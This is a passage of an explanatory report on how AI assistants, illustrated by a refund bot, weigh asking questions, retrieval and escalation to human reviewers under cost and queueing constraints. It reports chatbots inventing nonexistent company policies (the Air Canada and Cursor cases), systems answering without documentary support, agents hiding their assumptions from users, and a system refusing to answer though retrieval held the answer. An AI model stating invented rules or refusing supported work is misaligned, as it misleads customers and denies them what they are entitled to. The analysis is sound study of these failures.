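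A few findings suggest that users often won't notice an assistant's errors, and so can't correct them. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who had answered clarifying questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing the response, compared with 81 seconds for those who hadn't. They took no longer over responses that broke one of their requirements. Review time alone doesn't show that they missed more errors, since people who have just spelled out their requirements may know where to look. Still, an assistant that asks questions perhaps shouldn't count on users to check its work as carefully afterwards.

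When an agent makes an assumption, it also does little to help the user notice. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) gave five data-science agents tasks that didn't say which column of the data to predict, or how the result would be scored. No model invited the user to correct its assumption in more than 4% of its final answers. In 64% of runs, Gemini 3 Flash wrote in its working that the column was unclear, but it never told the user they could change the choice.

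### REVOIR: asking or acting when users can correct

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built the possibility of correction into REVOIR. It lists several things the user might mean, gives each a weight according to how well it fits the conversation, and compares two values:

value of acting = expected quality of the result now − cost of the message + expected value of a second attempt after a correction − cost of the correction

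value of asking = expected value of acting after the answer − cost of the question − cost of the answer

REVOIR asks the user a question if the value of asking is higher than the value of acting. To estimate the value of asking in the question-answering test, a language model writes five candidate questions and simulates a reply to each one for every possible meaning of the user's request. If the user cannot correct the result, the last two terms in the value of acting disappear.

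The cost of a message depends on its length. The user sets a budget of B words, and the cost is

0 for a message of up to B words, and (number of words − B) / B for a longer one

If the budget for the user's replies is 50 words, a 75-word reply carries a penalty of 0.5, on a scale where a perfect answer is worth 1. The penalty reflects the effort of reading and answering but not the interruption or the risk that the user gives up, so ten short questions carry no penalty if the replies stay within the budget.

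REVOIR also assumes that users are very attentive. In the question-answering test, it sets the chance of a correction equal to the chance that its top-ranked reading is wrong, which amounts to setting d to 1. Nine people who reviewed a sample of the conversations agreed with the simulated user on 72 of 89 verdicts. But they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, and 6 of those 10 conflicted with the user's intended meaning. Real users may therefore let through mistakes that the simulated user corrected.

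The test used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions such as "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which has a different answer for the 1947 film and the 1994 remake. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 1. The table gives results for the small Llama-3.1-8B model. Where a budget applies, it is 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user. ReAct is a common way of prompting a model to reason step by step and decide whether to ask.

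| Method | Questions, no corrections allowed | Score | Questions + corrections, when allowed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | – | – |
| REVOIR | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.00 + 1.25 | 0.564 |
| REIGN | 1.96 | 0.526 | 2.24 + 1.39 | 0.560 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 + 0.64 | 0.568 |

REVOIR asked half as many questions when the user could correct it, while the other two methods asked more. Its scores in this comparison are no better than ReAct's, but with corrections allowed it needed the user's help less than half as often. With GPT-5.4-mini and a larger Llama model, it also scored higher than ReAct.

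Later questions seem to be worth much less than early ones, and they probably burden the user more. In the same experiment, without corrections, raising the word budgets fourfold increased REVOIR's questions from 1.94 to 5.57 and its score from 0.537 to 0.553. Each extra question added about 0.004, compared with 0.022 per question for the first two, though some of that early gain may come from other differences between REVOIR and answering at once.

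The second test, ADAPT, simulates a household assistant that has to cook a meal for someone without knowing their preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. With examples of users' preferences in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 59% of preferences for users in those examples and 56% for new users, and asked about 2 questions per task. A model fine-tuned to ask good questions satisfied 44% and 43%, respectively, and asked nearly 10. A model that asked at every opportunity satisfied 51–52% and asked 22.

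The fine-tuned model was trained on the example users, so both methods had some information about them. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied 50–52%. It did this well only when it tracked each preference separately. A version that compared complete sets of preferences satisfied 33–36%, about the same as ReAct, so the formula alone doesn't explain the result. ADAPT also provides little evidence about user friction, because the penalty for each question was close to zero (0.0005). REVOIR stopped after two questions because the expected benefit of a third was small.

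Ordinary reasoning models don't seem to make this comparison on their own. When the researchers raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort above "low", ReAct asked very few questions, and its answers didn't consistently improve. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues infer that the models use the extra reasoning to write a better answer instead of to check whether they have understood the request. If a retailer raised its assistant's reasoning effort, the assistant might therefore ask fewer questions about worn boots, even though it would need to ask just as often.

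Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered the Santa question without asking for clarification, by listing the actors from four versions of the story. With more reasoning, its direct answers outscored every method that asked questions, partly because the scoring didn't penalise length. The user has to read more but doesn't have to answer a question. A refund assistant could similarly say, "If you haven't worn the boots outside, use this return label; if you have, we can't refund them."

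### How people make the same choice

People also avoid asking questions by covering every possibility, at least when the list is short. In their first experiment, Tsvilodub and colleagues gave 125 people situations such as one in which a customer asks a bartender, "What drinks do you have?" The bar had either four drinks or eight, half cocktails and half soft drinks. In some versions the customer was equally likely to want either kind, and in others the customer was almost certain to want one kind. Participants could list everything, list one kind, or ask what the customer wanted.

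With eight drinks, people asked more often when they were unsure of the customer's taste. With four, uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked, and they tended to recite the whole list instead. The researchers fitted a model that values a perfectly suited answer at 1 and subtracts an estimated 0.32 for reciting eight drinks and 0.11 for reciting four. People were as likely to ask as not when they stood to lose 0.18 by answering straight away.

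The 0.18 may reflect the cost of asking, but the experiments never varied that cost. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest varying it by adding time pressure or changing the social setting, since asking a superior can make someone look incompetent. In their second experiment, with the kitchen cabinets, adding a third cabinet made people less willing to act but no more willing to ask. People may therefore decide in two stages, first using a rough threshold to judge whether they know enough, then weighing the possible actions only if they do.

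### Needless questions and silent defaults

Language models respond to what they are told about the user's time. Pu and colleagues removed important details from 100 tasks and gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a tool for asking a simulated user about them. One version of the instructions described the user as a supervisor sitting in on the session, and another described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Each row covers 300 runs, and the gain is the percentage-point increase in partial progress over the 39.3% achieved without the tool.

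| Description of the user | Questions | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 |
| None | 186 | 23.3 |
| Working on other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Supervisor, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |

Describing the user as busy removed a third of the questions, about 0.2 per task, but also more than a quarter of the benefit. As a rough estimate, if each point of progress were worth as much as one more correct refund in a hundred, the lost benefit would be 6.6% of $60, or $3.96 per task. The change would break even only if each question cost the user $19. That is far more than a question would plausibly cost in the boots example, though an interruption could cost a real executive that much.

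Instructions can also make a model ask too many questions or too few. Stoisser and colleagues tested two policies on pairs of tasks, in which one task was clear and the other was ambiguous because a crucial detail was missing. The permissive policy allowed one question, while the conservative policy warned that unnecessary questions carried a penalty. When the missing detail was the scoring method, GPT-5.4 under the permissive policy asked a question on every ambiguous task, but also on 87% of the clear ones. Under the conservative policy, it asked no questions on either kind of task. Many of the needless questions were about matters of taste or things the prompt already stated.

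In these tests, agents that couldn't ask about an unclear prediction target silently chose the wrong one in 39–63% of runs. GPT-5.4's average score fell from 0.61 on the clear tasks to 0.32 on the ambiguous ones, but rose to 0.52 on the ambiguous ones when it could ask one question.

At the refund prices, a needless question wastes $1, while a useful one saves $23. At the rates GPT-5.4 asked questions, a hundred clear cases would produce $87 worth of needless questions, so the permissive policy would be cheaper if there were at least four ambiguous cases for every hundred clear ones. If a question cost $5, there would need to be at least 23. A better model can avoid much of this trade-off. Under the conservative policy, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 94% of the tasks with an unclear target and none of the clear tasks. But every question within the permitted scope got a truthful answer in these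 tests, so $23 is the most a retailer could expect to save from a useful question.

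## What retrieval costs, and the harm of invented policy

A search of the retailer's guidance is by far the cheapest remedy, at $0.10. It uses some computing power and takes a few seconds. Real prices can be lower still. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, paid under $900 for about 16,000 answers, most of them from commercial retrieval systems, and 33,000 automated grades. Even if the grading was free, an answer cost them less than 6 cents. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes its answer from documents that a search returns.)

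A $0.10 search is worth trying even when it will probably fail. Finding the right text would save an expected $24, so searching would break even if one search in 240 found it and the other 239 did no harm. But a search can also return a text that is wrong for the case, and an assistant that relies on it may make a $60 mistake it would otherwise have avoided.

### Whether to search at all

Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, price a search by the delay it causes. Their model can answer a question directly or search once first. A correct direct answer earns 1 point, a correct answer after a search earns γ points, where γ is a discount between 0 and 1, and a wrong answer earns nothing. The model should search when

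γ × chance of being right after a search ≥ chance of being right without one

Suppose the delay takes 5% off the value of a correct refund decision, so γ is 0.95. If the assistant can find the holiday memo, searching scores 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 and acting at once scores 0.60, so it should search. In the bereavement case, a search can't settle anything and lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.57, so the assistant shouldn't search.

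Ding and colleagues tested a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 questions about obscure facts. For each question, they drew γ at random between 0.10 and 0.65, so searching always reduced the value of a correct answer by at least 35%.

| Who decides whether to search | Searched | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: never search | 0% | 0.226 | 0.226 |
| Nobody: always search | 100% | 0.578 | 0.213 |
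| The model, without reasoning first | 97.7% | 0.619 | 0.244 |
| The model, after reasoning | 61.4% | 0.501 | 0.283 |
| The model, after reasoning, with corrected confidence | 65.3% | 0.512 | 0.293 |

Without reasoning, the model searched almost every time, whatever the penalty for searching. With reasoning it searched less, but γ still had little influence on its choice. It tended to answer if it could produce a plausible candidate and search if it couldn't. Its stated confidence was a poor guide, differing from its actual accuracy by 62 percentage points on average. A fitted correction cut the gap to 3 points. Putting the corrected figure in the prompt raised the reward by only 0.01, but the model now searched more when the penalty was small and less when it was large.

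The model seems able to weigh costs once it has good probabilities. In a simpler game, it could pay to look inside a box before guessing which box held a prize. It followed the best strategy in 94% of games when the prompt listed the probabilities, and in 23% when the prompt didn't.

These discounts are much harsher than those a refund desk faces, so searching by default is reasonable for a refund desk. The larger problem for the retailer is that Ding and colleagues use one average success rate for all searches. That average doesn't show whether the guidance covers the case at hand, or whether the assistant could tell if it didn't.

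### Five results of one search

A *visible failure* is one the system can detect, so it can try another remedy. Whether a failed search is visible depends on what it returns. For example, the customer who bought boots on 10 December writes on 15 January, after the 30-day deadline.

The search may return the right memo, which extends the deadline to the end of January. The assistant should then check that the memo covers the purchase date and the product, pay the refund, and cite the memo in its reply so that somebody can verify it. But a system may not use the right text even when it has it. The systems that Do Rosario and colleagues tested include one sold by their employer, CustomGPT.ai. In their pilot runs, a third of that system's failures were refusals to answer even though the search had returned the answer.

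If the search returns nothing, the assistant can tell that it failed. It is still 60% sure and has lost 10 cents. It can try other words, such as "Christmas" or "extended deadline", and pass the case to a reviewer if those fail too. How many failed searches it should tolerate depends on what the other remedies cost. It should not treat an empty result as proof that the 30-day rule has no exceptions, because the memo may exist but not be in the searchable files.

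An outdated memo is more dangerous. Suppose the search finds last season's memo, which extended the deadline only to 10 January. The memo is genuine and covers this situation, so the assistant refuses the refund with more confidence than before. Asking the model how sure it is won't help. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that some uncertainty comes from unreliable tools and changing surroundings, and that introspection on the model can't estimate it. The assistant has to look for a date or expiry date on the memo, or for a later memo. The retailer can make this failure visible by putting an expiry date on every memo, or prevent it by deleting old ones.

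The search may also return two memos that conflict. Customer service has extended the deadline for all holiday purchases, while the footwear department allows 30 days for shoes without exception. The assistant can notice the conflict only if it reads both memos. It should then look for a written rule of precedence, for example that the later memo overrides the earlier one. If there isn't one, the case has become one of contested meaning, and the assistant should send it to a reviewer with both memos.

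*SoK* (2026), a survey of agents that run their own searches, lists conflicting documents as one reason models make false claims even after retrieval. It also warns that an agent can carry an early mistake into its later searches. An assistant that has settled on the footwear memo might next search for "30-day limit on shoes" and find more text that seems to agree.

The fifth result is a relevant text that doesn't settle the question. In the bereavement case, a search for "hardship" might find a training page on how to speak to customers in hardship. The word appears in every paragraph, so the search seems to have succeeded, but the page never defines it. One way to catch this failure is to ask whether a manager who would pay and a manager who would refuse could both accept every sentence on the page. If they could, the page doesn't settle the question, and the assistant should escalate.

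### How often systems answer anyway

Do Rosario and colleagues tested a situation much like the fifth. They collected one document for each of 1,000 factual questions, but 18 of the documents didn't contain the answer. They put those 18 questions to three commercial systems three times each. The correct response was to decline, but CustomGPT.ai's system answered 9 of the 54 times, OpenAI's 12 times and Google's 53 times. On the full set of questions, all three were right 97–98% of the time when they answered, so they differed mainly in how often they answered without support.

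Many of the unsupported answers were correct, including 33 of the 53 from Google's system, presumably because the model had learned the facts in training. A retailer's assistant can't count on that, because a model that has never seen an internal memo can only guess its contents. The sample is small and the questions concern general knowledge. The researchers also had a commercial interest in the result, although theirs was the only one of the three systems not instructed to decline when the documents had no answer.

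A correct answer scored 1, a wrong or unsupported one −4 and a refusal 0. Under this scoring, answering has a positive expected score only above 80% confidence, which matches the earlier break-even threshold for help that costs a fifth as much as a mistake. Google's system had the highest plain accuracy, 96.8%, but OpenAI's scored higher once wrong answers were penalized (0.862 against 0.793). CustomGPT.ai's scored lowest, 0.767, because it declined 11% of the questions, although fewer than 2% had no answer in the documents.

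The most detailed recent measurement of hallucination in statements about rules comes from law. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight systems on 317 questions about the EU's data-protection law and a national civil code, and split each answer into separate claims. Depending on the system and the law, 8.3% to 48.3% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or didn't support. The researchers also report a stricter rate that counts only contradicted claims, but it is higher than the broader rate in 5 of their 16 results. That shouldn't be possible if the stricter rate counts a subset of the same claims, so the broader rate is safer to rely on.

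The best system combined GPT-5 with a keyword search. Only 1.5% of its claims about data-protection law were faulty, but its answers averaged 18 claims each, and 20.1% of the answers contained at least one faulty claim. A refund assistant that gives its decision and quotes one sentence of the policy has far fewer chances to state a false rule. On a separate set of human-written questions, Das and colleagues also found high error rates when the question contained a false assumption. A refund assistant would face such a question if a customer wrote "since you accept late returns after a bereavement" and the policy had no such exception.

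Figures from customer service vary just as widely, partly because they count different things. *K-FinHallu* (2026) estimates that 21.9% of 2,265 answers from a working financial chatbot were hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements. Human assessors had flagged 960 answers for various errors, including outdated source documents, and experts confirmed hallucinations in about half of the 434 they examined closely. The estimate assumes a similar hallucination rate among the rest of the flagged answers.

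Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, report a lower figure for a customer-support agent they rewarded for claims it could support from its search results, instead of training it to imitate human operators. An offline test flagged 8.6% of the agent's text answers, compared with 13.6% for a version trained by ordinary fine-tuning on examples. About a quarter of the factual claims in the operators' replies lacked full support in the company's knowledge base and records. Experienced staff probably know things nobody has written down, and an assistant that copies them learns to state rules it can't look up.

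At the low end, *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) reports a rate of unsupported claims below 0.1% for an agent strictly instructed to rely on retrieved articles, compared with 4.8–6.2% for simpler retrieval systems. These figures come from the company's own simulation, with a language model as the judge. The judge counted only claims that the retrieved articles didn't support, so accurately repeating an outdated article would not have counted as an error.

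### Invented policy

An *invented policy* is a rule that the system presents as existing guidance when no such rule exists. The assistant might refuse the January boots by writing "Our holiday extension doesn't cover footwear", when the retailer has never excluded footwear. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) puts fabricated rules and outdated information in the same error category, but they need different repairs, because deleting an old memo fixes outdated information but doesn't stop the system from inventing rules.

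The wrongful refusal costs $60, like any other wrong decision, but the false rule also makes the customer less likely to object, because customers have little reason to argue with what looks like a written rule. Suppose the assistant is 60% sure that it should refuse, and that correcting a mistake costs $2, as before. If it admits that it found no rule on holiday purchases, perhaps 80% of the customers it wrongly refuses will object, and refusing costs 0.4 × (0.8 × $2 + 0.2 × $60) = $5.44 on average. If it cites an exclusion for footwear, perhaps only 20% will object, and the average cost rises to $19.36. The 80% and 20% figures are made up.

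Customers also make plans around what a company tells them. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns Jake Moffatt, a passenger whose grandmother died in November 2022. While looking for a flight, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on the airline's site that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied within days, and spent the winter writing to the airline. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund.

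Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fare, which was roughly what Moffatt would have received under the nonexistent rule. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

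This is a single small-claims decision, and other courts may rule differently. It also isn't clear that a language model caused the error. The airline told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, so the false rule could have come from a script or an old document, though its source made no difference to the damages.

The second well-known case involves Cursor, an AI program for writing code. In April 2025, its users were logged out when they switched between devices. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that customers who asked why received an email from "Sam" saying this was expected under a new login policy. Sam was a bot, and no such policy existed. One email, which eWeek quotes from a deleted Reddit post, described a limit of one device per subscription as a "core security feature".

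Co-founder Michael Truell apologised and blamed an AI hallucination and a bug in how the program managed logins, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. The invented rule made the bug look intended, so anyone who believed the email had no reason to report it. Goldman mentions reports of cancelled subscriptions but gives no number. The company posted a correction on Reddit three hours after the thread began, according to CX Today's *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*, and by then the story had spread.

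One bot may answer everyone who has the same problem, so a false rule can reach many people before anyone notices. If the refund assistant guessed separately for fifty holiday customers, it would make about twenty mistakes, costing $1,200 in total. If it refused all fifty under an exclusion that doesn't exist, and each was due a refund, the cost would be $3,000. None of these cases would reach a reviewer, so the retailer might learn about the rule from a complaint or a Reddit post.

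### When the policy leaves the answer open

An assistant can also invent policy by presenting one reading of an unclear rule as the rule itself. If it tells the bereaved customer that "hardship" covers only money trouble, it states one manager's opinion as company policy.

In *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) studied how agents handle unclear rules of this kind, using passages from Amazon's return policy that allow more than one reading. One passage requires returned items to be unused, with tags attached, seals intact and the original packaging, but doesn't specify whether a missing box rules out the refund or only reduces it. From such passages they built 40 return requests, each with at least two defensible outcomes, and combined them with 10 customer personalities. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.6-35B each acted as the service agent, and GPT-4o-mini played the customer.

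All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of the 400 scenarios, and in 13.3% each reached a different one. When the researchers repeated a sample of scenarios, pairs of GPT-4.1 runs matched 69.5% of the time, but pairs of GPT-OSS runs matched only 28.6% of the time. An agent this unstable will treat customers with identical cases differently, though it may not repeat the same false rule to everyone.

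Task selection explains some of the disagreement. From 60 candidates, the researchers kept the 35 on which repeated runs of a single model had given different outcomes, and added only five on which the outcomes had been the same. But the ambiguity is real, since three human experts who looked at ten of the tasks disagreed about which outcomes were plausible on nine of them.

GPT-5.4 then scored, from 1 to 5, how well the policy supported what the agent wrote during the conversation and how well it supported the final decision.

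| Agent | Support in conversation | Support for final decision | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.98 | 3.81 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5 | 4.02 | 3.78 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.73 | 3.43 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 3.10 | 2.70 | 0.40 |

All four agents kept closer to the policy when discussing it than when deciding. Part of the gap may be unavoidable, because an agent can describe an unclear rule accurately but can't find full support in it for any one outcome. Consistent with this explanation, support for the agent's statements stayed at or near the top of the scale until the end in conversations that ended in escalation, but fell further in those that ended in a refund. The gaps are also small for such a subjective scale. Pairs of human annotators rating the same conversations gave identical scores only 23% of the time, though their scores were within one point 72% of the time.

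Although every request was ambiguous by design, the agents escalated only 16% of them. They granted a full refund in 34% and refused a refund in 18%. At the prices in the refund case, escalating a contested case costs $16 and acting alone costs $24, so an assistant that escalated this rarely would lose money on most of them. The agents in the experiment did not have these prices.

Borkakoty and colleagues also tested the agents on 80 scenarios using a version of the policy with the ambiguities resolved. The average score for following the policy rose by 0.26 points. A retailer could likewise have someone with authority write down what "hardship" covers, and the assistant could then settle the next bereavement case with a 10-cent search.

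## What escalation costs when reviewers are scarce

The $10 cost of an escalation includes $2 for delay, but the $2 delay charge is correct at only one level of demand. When more cases reach the same reviewer, each case waits longer and delays more of the others, so the next escalation costs more even if the reviewer spends no more time on it.

### One reviewer, ten cases an hour

Suppose one reviewer handles all the escalated refunds. She needs six minutes for each on average, so she can finish 10 an hour, and at $8 a case her time costs $80 an hour. Cases arrive at random, and some take her longer than others. If *a* cases arrive per hour, the simplest model in queueing theory gives

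mean time to an answer = 1 / (10 − a) hours

When 8 cases arrive an hour, a customer waits half an hour for six minutes of work because other cases are ahead of hers. At 9.5 an hour, she waits two hours. At 10 or more, the queue grows without limit. This happens even at exactly 10 because the reviewer loses working time whenever the queue is empty and never has spare time to make it up.

To find what one more case adds, multiply the arrivals per hour by the mean time. This gives the total delay that builds up each hour, a / (10 − a), which is 4 hours at 8 arrivals and about 4.26 hours at 8.1. An extra tenth of a case has added 0.26 hours, or 2.6 hours per whole case. For very small increases, the figure is

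marginal delay = 10 / (10 − a)²

which is 2.5 hours at 8 arrivals. The extra case itself waits for half an hour of that. The other two hours fall on other customers. If an hour of waiting costs a customer $0.80 (another invented price), the delay costs $2, as in the original price list.

A reviewer's help with a contested case reduces expected error cost by $18, not counting the cost of her time. The table subtracts $8 for labour and the cost of the marginal delay.

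| Arrivals per hour | Mean time to an answer | Delay added by one more case | Cost of that delay | Net value of escalating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 hours | 0.4 hours | $0.32 | $9.68 |
| 8 | 0.5 hours | 2.5 hours | $2 | $8 |
| 9 | 1 hour | 10 hours | $8 | $2 |
| 9.5 | 2 hours | 40 hours | $32 | −$22 |
| 10 or more | no limit | no limit | no limit | – |

Escalation is no longer worthwhile once the delay costs $10, which is 12.5 hours at $0.80 an hour. Setting 10 / (10 − a)² equal to 12.5 gives about 9.1 arrivals an hour. The reviewer should therefore be idle about 9% of the time, even while the assistant is guessing at cases she could have decided better.

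At 9.5 arrivals an hour, escalating a case has a net value of −$22, because 38 of the 40 hours of delay it adds fall on other people. A manager who looks only at the average wait would put the value at $8.40, because the average customer waits two hours, which costs $1.60.

The limit of 9.1 arrivals depends on how much waiting costs. If the customers were stranded travellers and an hour of waiting cost them $8, escalation would stop being worthwhile at 7.2 arrivals. Real cases also tend to arrive in bursts, which makes queues longer than this model predicts.

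A single surge in submissions can take reviewers months to clear. In *Flow-by-Flow*, a proposal for limiting how much AI-assisted work reaches human reviewers, Naito (2026) reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. The resulting backlog depends on how much spare capacity the office had. If ordinary months used 80% of its capacity, December's applications would take 2.16 months to process at full capacity. The 1.16 months' worth left over at the end of December would take nearly six more months to clear using the spare 20%.

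### A price that changes with the backlog

The average arrival rate is only a rough guide, since a queue may be empty at ten o'clock and full by noon. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, criticise earlier models for assuming a fixed price for human help. In their model, the price is the labour cost plus a shadow price, which is the increase in all future costs from having one more case in the queue. They prove that the shadow price never falls as the backlog grows, so a system that minimises total cost becomes more selective about what it escalates.

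Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, apply the same idea to a language model backed by human experts. Time passes in rounds, with at most one new question in each. The cost of a round is

holding cost × cases waiting + review cost if the system escalates + error cost if it answers alone and is wrong

The system escalates a question when

error cost × (1 − chance that the model is right) > marginal cost of escalation

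The marginal cost of escalating, c, is the review cost plus the expected cost that one more waiting case adds to all later rounds. The confidence threshold for acting is still 1 − c/L, as in the earlier break-even rule, but c now depends on the backlog. With a perfect reviewer at the refund prices, the threshold is 0.83 when another case adds $2 of delay and 0.33 when it adds $32. At $32, the assistant should act on an answer it is only 40% confident in rather than escalate.

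Long queues are costly in this model because every waiting case adds a holding cost each round. In the main experiments, a wrong answer costs 1, a review 0.25 and each round of waiting 0.03 per case, and the expert finishes a case in 35% of rounds. The holding cost of clearing four waiting cases averages 0.86, while that of clearing eight averages 3.1, slightly more than the cost of three wrong answers.

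### Learning only from escalated cases

The rule depends on knowing how often the model is right at each confidence level. The researchers measured confidence by having the model answer each question 20 times and counting how many answers agreed with the most common one. But even when all 20 answers to a medical question agreed, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was wrong 21% of the time.

The system has to learn these accuracies from its experts, and it only gets feedback on the cases it escalates. If a refund assistant pays a customer without review, nobody tells it whether the payment was right. Feedback on escalated cases also arrives late, because they have to wait in the queue. An assistant that starts with a few lucky guesses at one confidence level may stop escalating at that level, and then it no longer gets the feedback that would correct its mistake.

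The algorithm that Saketos and colleagues propose, KL-PBD, avoids this trap by using a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy. It works like this:

1. Assume at the start that the model is never right at any confidence level.
2. When a review comes back, update the share of correct answers at that level.
3. Calculate the lowest accuracy that is still reasonably consistent with those reviews. A statistical measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the KL in the name, determines what counts as consistent.
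4. Work out the current threshold from these pessimistic accuracies, the backlog and the costs.
5. Escalate if the pessimistic accuracy for the new case is below the threshold.

Suppose the system expects 100,000 questions in total. If the model was right in 18 of 20 reviewed cases at a given level, the formula gives a pessimistic accuracy of 34%. If it was right in 180 of 200, the formula gives 75%. The observed accuracy is 90% both times, but with a threshold of 73%, the system would escalate the next case after 20 reviews and answer it after 200. Early escalations therefore have a second benefit that isn't included in the $18, because the reviews let the system determine when it can stop escalating.

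### Results on medical and mathematical questions

The researchers tested KL-PBD in simulated queues, with questions from the mathematics datasets GSM8K and NuminaMath and the medical dataset MedMCQA. The table shows the extra cost for Qwen3-4B after 100,000 questions, compared with the best policy for someone who knew the true accuracies from the start. One unit of cost equals one wrong answer. KL-PBD+ is a less cautious version of the algorithm.

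| Method | GSM8K | NuminaMath | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| KL-PBD+ | 35 | 108 | 40 |
| Uses the observed average, without pessimism | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Takes the model's agreement score as its accuracy | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |
| Learns the accuracies but ignores the backlog | 71 | 4,985 | 5,248 |

On MedMCQA, KL-PBD's excess is 0.001 wrong answers per question, or 6 cents if a mistake costs $60. Ignoring the backlog costs $3.15 per question. On GSM8K, ignoring the backlog does little harm, because the model is right about 95% of the time and rarely needs help.

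Taking the agreement score at face value beats the standard KL-PBD on NuminaMath, where the score is informative, but fails badly on MedMCQA, where it is only weakly related to accuracy. A retailer whose assistant is already well calibrated may not need the learning algorithm, but it would still need a threshold that adjusts to the queue.

The method without pessimism is also erratic. With an even smaller model on NuminaMath, its excess cost ranged from 11 to 10,658 across 100 runs, and the runs that escalated least tended to do worst. Some runs got stuck with an overconfident estimate.

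Accounting for the backlog helps only when there is one. In a separate test on MedMCQA with 50,000 questions, the researchers varied the expert's speed. When the expert finished every case before the next arrived, KL-PBD+ and its counterpart that ignores the queue both had an excess cost of 42. When the expert finished a case in only one round in five, the excess cost was 36 for KL-PBD+ and 8,605 for its counterpart.

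Slow experts also make the service less accurate, even when the system uses them well. On artificial data with somewhat different prices, the same change in speed, from every round to one round in five, cut the share of correct answers from 99% to 77% and the average threshold from 0.875 to 0.27. A company's accuracy figure for its assistant and reviewers together therefore depends partly on its staffing.

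### Experts who are always right

The work's main weakness is its assumption that experts always give the correct answer. In the experiments, the "expert" is the dataset's answer key, but no such key exists for the bereavement case.

With a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, the threshold at a marginal cost of $10 is 0.73. An assistant that assumes a perfect reviewer would set it at 0.83 and escalate cases between those two levels at a loss. It would also send too many contested cases to the queue, because it would value each review at $24 instead of $18. It would keep escalating up to 9.3 arrivals an hour, where one more case adds 20 hours of delay.

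Wrong reviews also corrupt what the system learns. Suppose an assistant decides correctly 95% of the time at some confidence level, and the reviewer makes independent mistakes in 10% of cases. They will agree 86% of the time, so the assistant will seem less accurate than it is and may keep escalating cases it handles better than the reviewer does. If reviewers instead approve whatever they see, the assistant appears nearly perfect and stops escalating.

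### Deciding now and reviewing later

Content moderation has the same shortage of reviewers on a much larger scale. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in the spring of 2023, or about 4 million posts per reviewer each month.

In the paper's model, the AI system immediately keeps or removes a post, and that decision stands until a reviewer changes it. Waiting is therefore harmful only if the first decision was wrong. A post also has a limited life, after which nobody reads it and a review has no value. The paper compares the expected loss with and without a review. Without one, the loss lasts for the post's whole life. If the post joins the queue, the loss lasts only until the review, but other posts have to wait longer.

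Their algorithm, BACID, admits a post for review if

β × expected loss per period × lifetime ≥ number of similar posts waiting

where β sets the exchange rate between errors and congestion. Suppose there is one type of post, with a lifetime of 100 periods and an expected loss of 0.4 per period. The formula for β gives 0.1, so the left side is 4 and the system admits a new post only if no more than four are waiting. A more harmful or longer-lived post could join a longer queue.

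Lykouris and Weng use a simple example to show why escalating every post and escalating none both fail. One post arrives in every period, and the reviewer can finish only half as many. If the AI decides everything alone, the reviewer's time is wasted. If every post joins the queue, the queue grows steadily, and posts reach the reviewer after their readers have gone. A fixed threshold for escalation can also waste the reviewer's time if none of the arriving posts meet it.

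They also found that the system can fail to get the feedback it needs to learn. In one of their examples, half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but the system has no data on videos yet. The queue of text posts is always longer, so the scheduling rule never selects a video for review, and the system leaves every video online. Their solution is to give priority in the queue to one post at a time whose review would help the system learn. A retailer could similarly reserve an occasional review slot for a type of refund its reviewers rarely see.

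Like Saketos and colleagues, Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers always find the truth. The main practical difference is that Lykouris and Weng have the system make a provisional decision before the review. A refund assistant could tell the bereaved customer "no for now, and a colleague will check", and the reviewer could correct the decision later. This is harmless only if the customer hasn't thrown the boots away by then.

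### Which cases deserve the reviewer's time

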